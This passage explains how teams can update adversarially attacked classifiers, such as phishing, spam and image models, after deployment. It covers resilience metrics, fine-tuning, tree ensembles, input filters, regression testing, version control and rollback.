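Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers should judge a defence partly by how quickly it recovers. The usual definition of robustness treats the model as fixed after deployment, so it doesn't address what to do once an attack succeeds. They propose that a *resilient* defence should stay accurate on clean inputs and known attacks, provide some protection against new attacks, and reach its normal standard against a new attack within a set time.

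The case for rapid updating is that nobody can list every attack in advance, and even the best models have almost no protection against some unseen ones. But an update can't help until the team has noticed the attack, and real attackers don't reveal their methods. Their inputs also arrive without correct labels or the unmodified originals. If the team trains on those inputs automatically, an attacker can send misleading ones to damage the model (*poisoning*). The position paper therefore also considers an easier case, in which the defender learns how the attack works and can apply it to labelled training data.

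Broad robustness matters most between the start of a new attack and the release of an update. Suppose phishers send 1,000 pages a day with a new disguise, and the team takes ten days to notice and four more to release an update. Over those 14 days, a filter that catches 10% of the pages lets 12,600 through, while one that catches 50% lets 7,000 through. Cutting the training time by five hours would stop fewer than 200 of the 12,600. For most teams, better monitoring and faster release will save more time than faster fine-tuning.

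Repeated updates may also bring diminishing returns. In *NetGuise* (2026), an attack on network traffic classifiers, each round of retraining recovered less than the one before because the attacker adapted too. A team therefore needs both broad training before release and a tested way to update afterwards.

### What an update requires for each kind of model

Every update starts with reproducing the attack. The team collects real examples, has people label them, and writes a program that makes the same changes to other inputs. It then runs the altered inputs through the deployed system to confirm that the attack works.

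If the team has a **training checkpoint**, it can fine-tune the model on the new attack while replaying the old ones. A low learning rate helps preserve what the model has learned. Dai and colleagues used 0.001, compared with 0.1 at the start of initial training. The team then exports the model again. This may change the rounding in a quantised file, so the team has to repeat the tests on the exported file and choose the decision threshold again. The whole process is much easier if the team has kept the training data, the attack programs and the exact versions of the training and export software.

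With a tree ensemble, the team can add altered examples to the training set and either boost a few more trees or refit the whole model. Adding trees is quick, but it leaves the old thresholds in place and makes the model larger. Refitting removes the old thresholds, and it keeps the model's defenses against earlier attacks as long as the training set still includes examples of each one. If the new attack relies on one feature that is easy to fake, removing that feature may work better than either option.

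Changing only an **input filter**, not the model, is often the fastest fix. If phishers start using a lookalike letter that the normalisation table doesn't contain, the team adds one entry. The team must still check legitimate messages for new false alarms and test the filter and model together, since a new rule can interfere with an earlier one.

Customers of a remote service have to wait for the supplier to update the model. They can send the supplier a small set of examples that reproduce the problem, and meanwhile add an input filter, lower the threshold or have a person review doubtful cases. Suppliers may also change a model without notice. Customers can detect most such changes by running the same few hundred inputs every day and comparing the scores.

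### Regression tests, old copies and rollback

A *regression test* checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The CIFAR-10 results show why updates need one. After the last update, the network fine-tuned only on the newest attack had a clean accuracy of 90.41%, higher than any other method in the first table of results, and was 69.03% accurate under Recolor, the attack it had just learned. A team that checked only those two figures would have released the network without knowing that its accuracy under StAdv was 3.93%.

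The team should keep the code for every earlier attack, along with the examples that succeeded. Saved examples are quick to replay, but they exploit the old model's mistakes, so the team also needs to run each attack afresh on the new version. Before testing, it should decide how much accuracy it will accept losing against any one attack and how many extra false alarms it will tolerate.

Old copies can remain in use long after an update. Chrome downloads its phishing models periodically, so a device that stays offline or blocks updates keeps its old ones. The server-side check can't catch phishing pages that an old model misses, because it runs only when the local model gives a page a high score. An app can limit the problem by giving each model an expiry date, and it can report which version it uses so the team knows how many users remain exposed.

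Attackers can also keep old copies of a classifier. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025) studied image classifiers that learn new classes in stages. Adversarial examples made on the model from an earlier stage often fooled later models, partly because the models were similar. Existing forms of adversarial training did not prevent this well enough. The same may happen with a fine-tuned update, since it also starts from the old weights. The regression tests should include new adversarial examples made on the previous release.

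The team needs to be able to return to the previous version (*rollback*) if an update causes trouble. The model, its threshold and its input filter should share one version number, because a threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for another. Many update systems block the installation of older versions, so the team may have to publish the old files under a new version number.

Releasing an update to a small share of users first reduces the need for rollback. If false alarms rose from 0.30% to 0.82%, as in the hardened spam filter described earlier, about 82 of 10,000 legitimate messages would be wrongly flagged instead of 30, too large a difference to be chance. But rolling back an update restores the weakness it fixed. If an input filter can block the new attack, the team should release the filter separately and leave it in place during the rollback.
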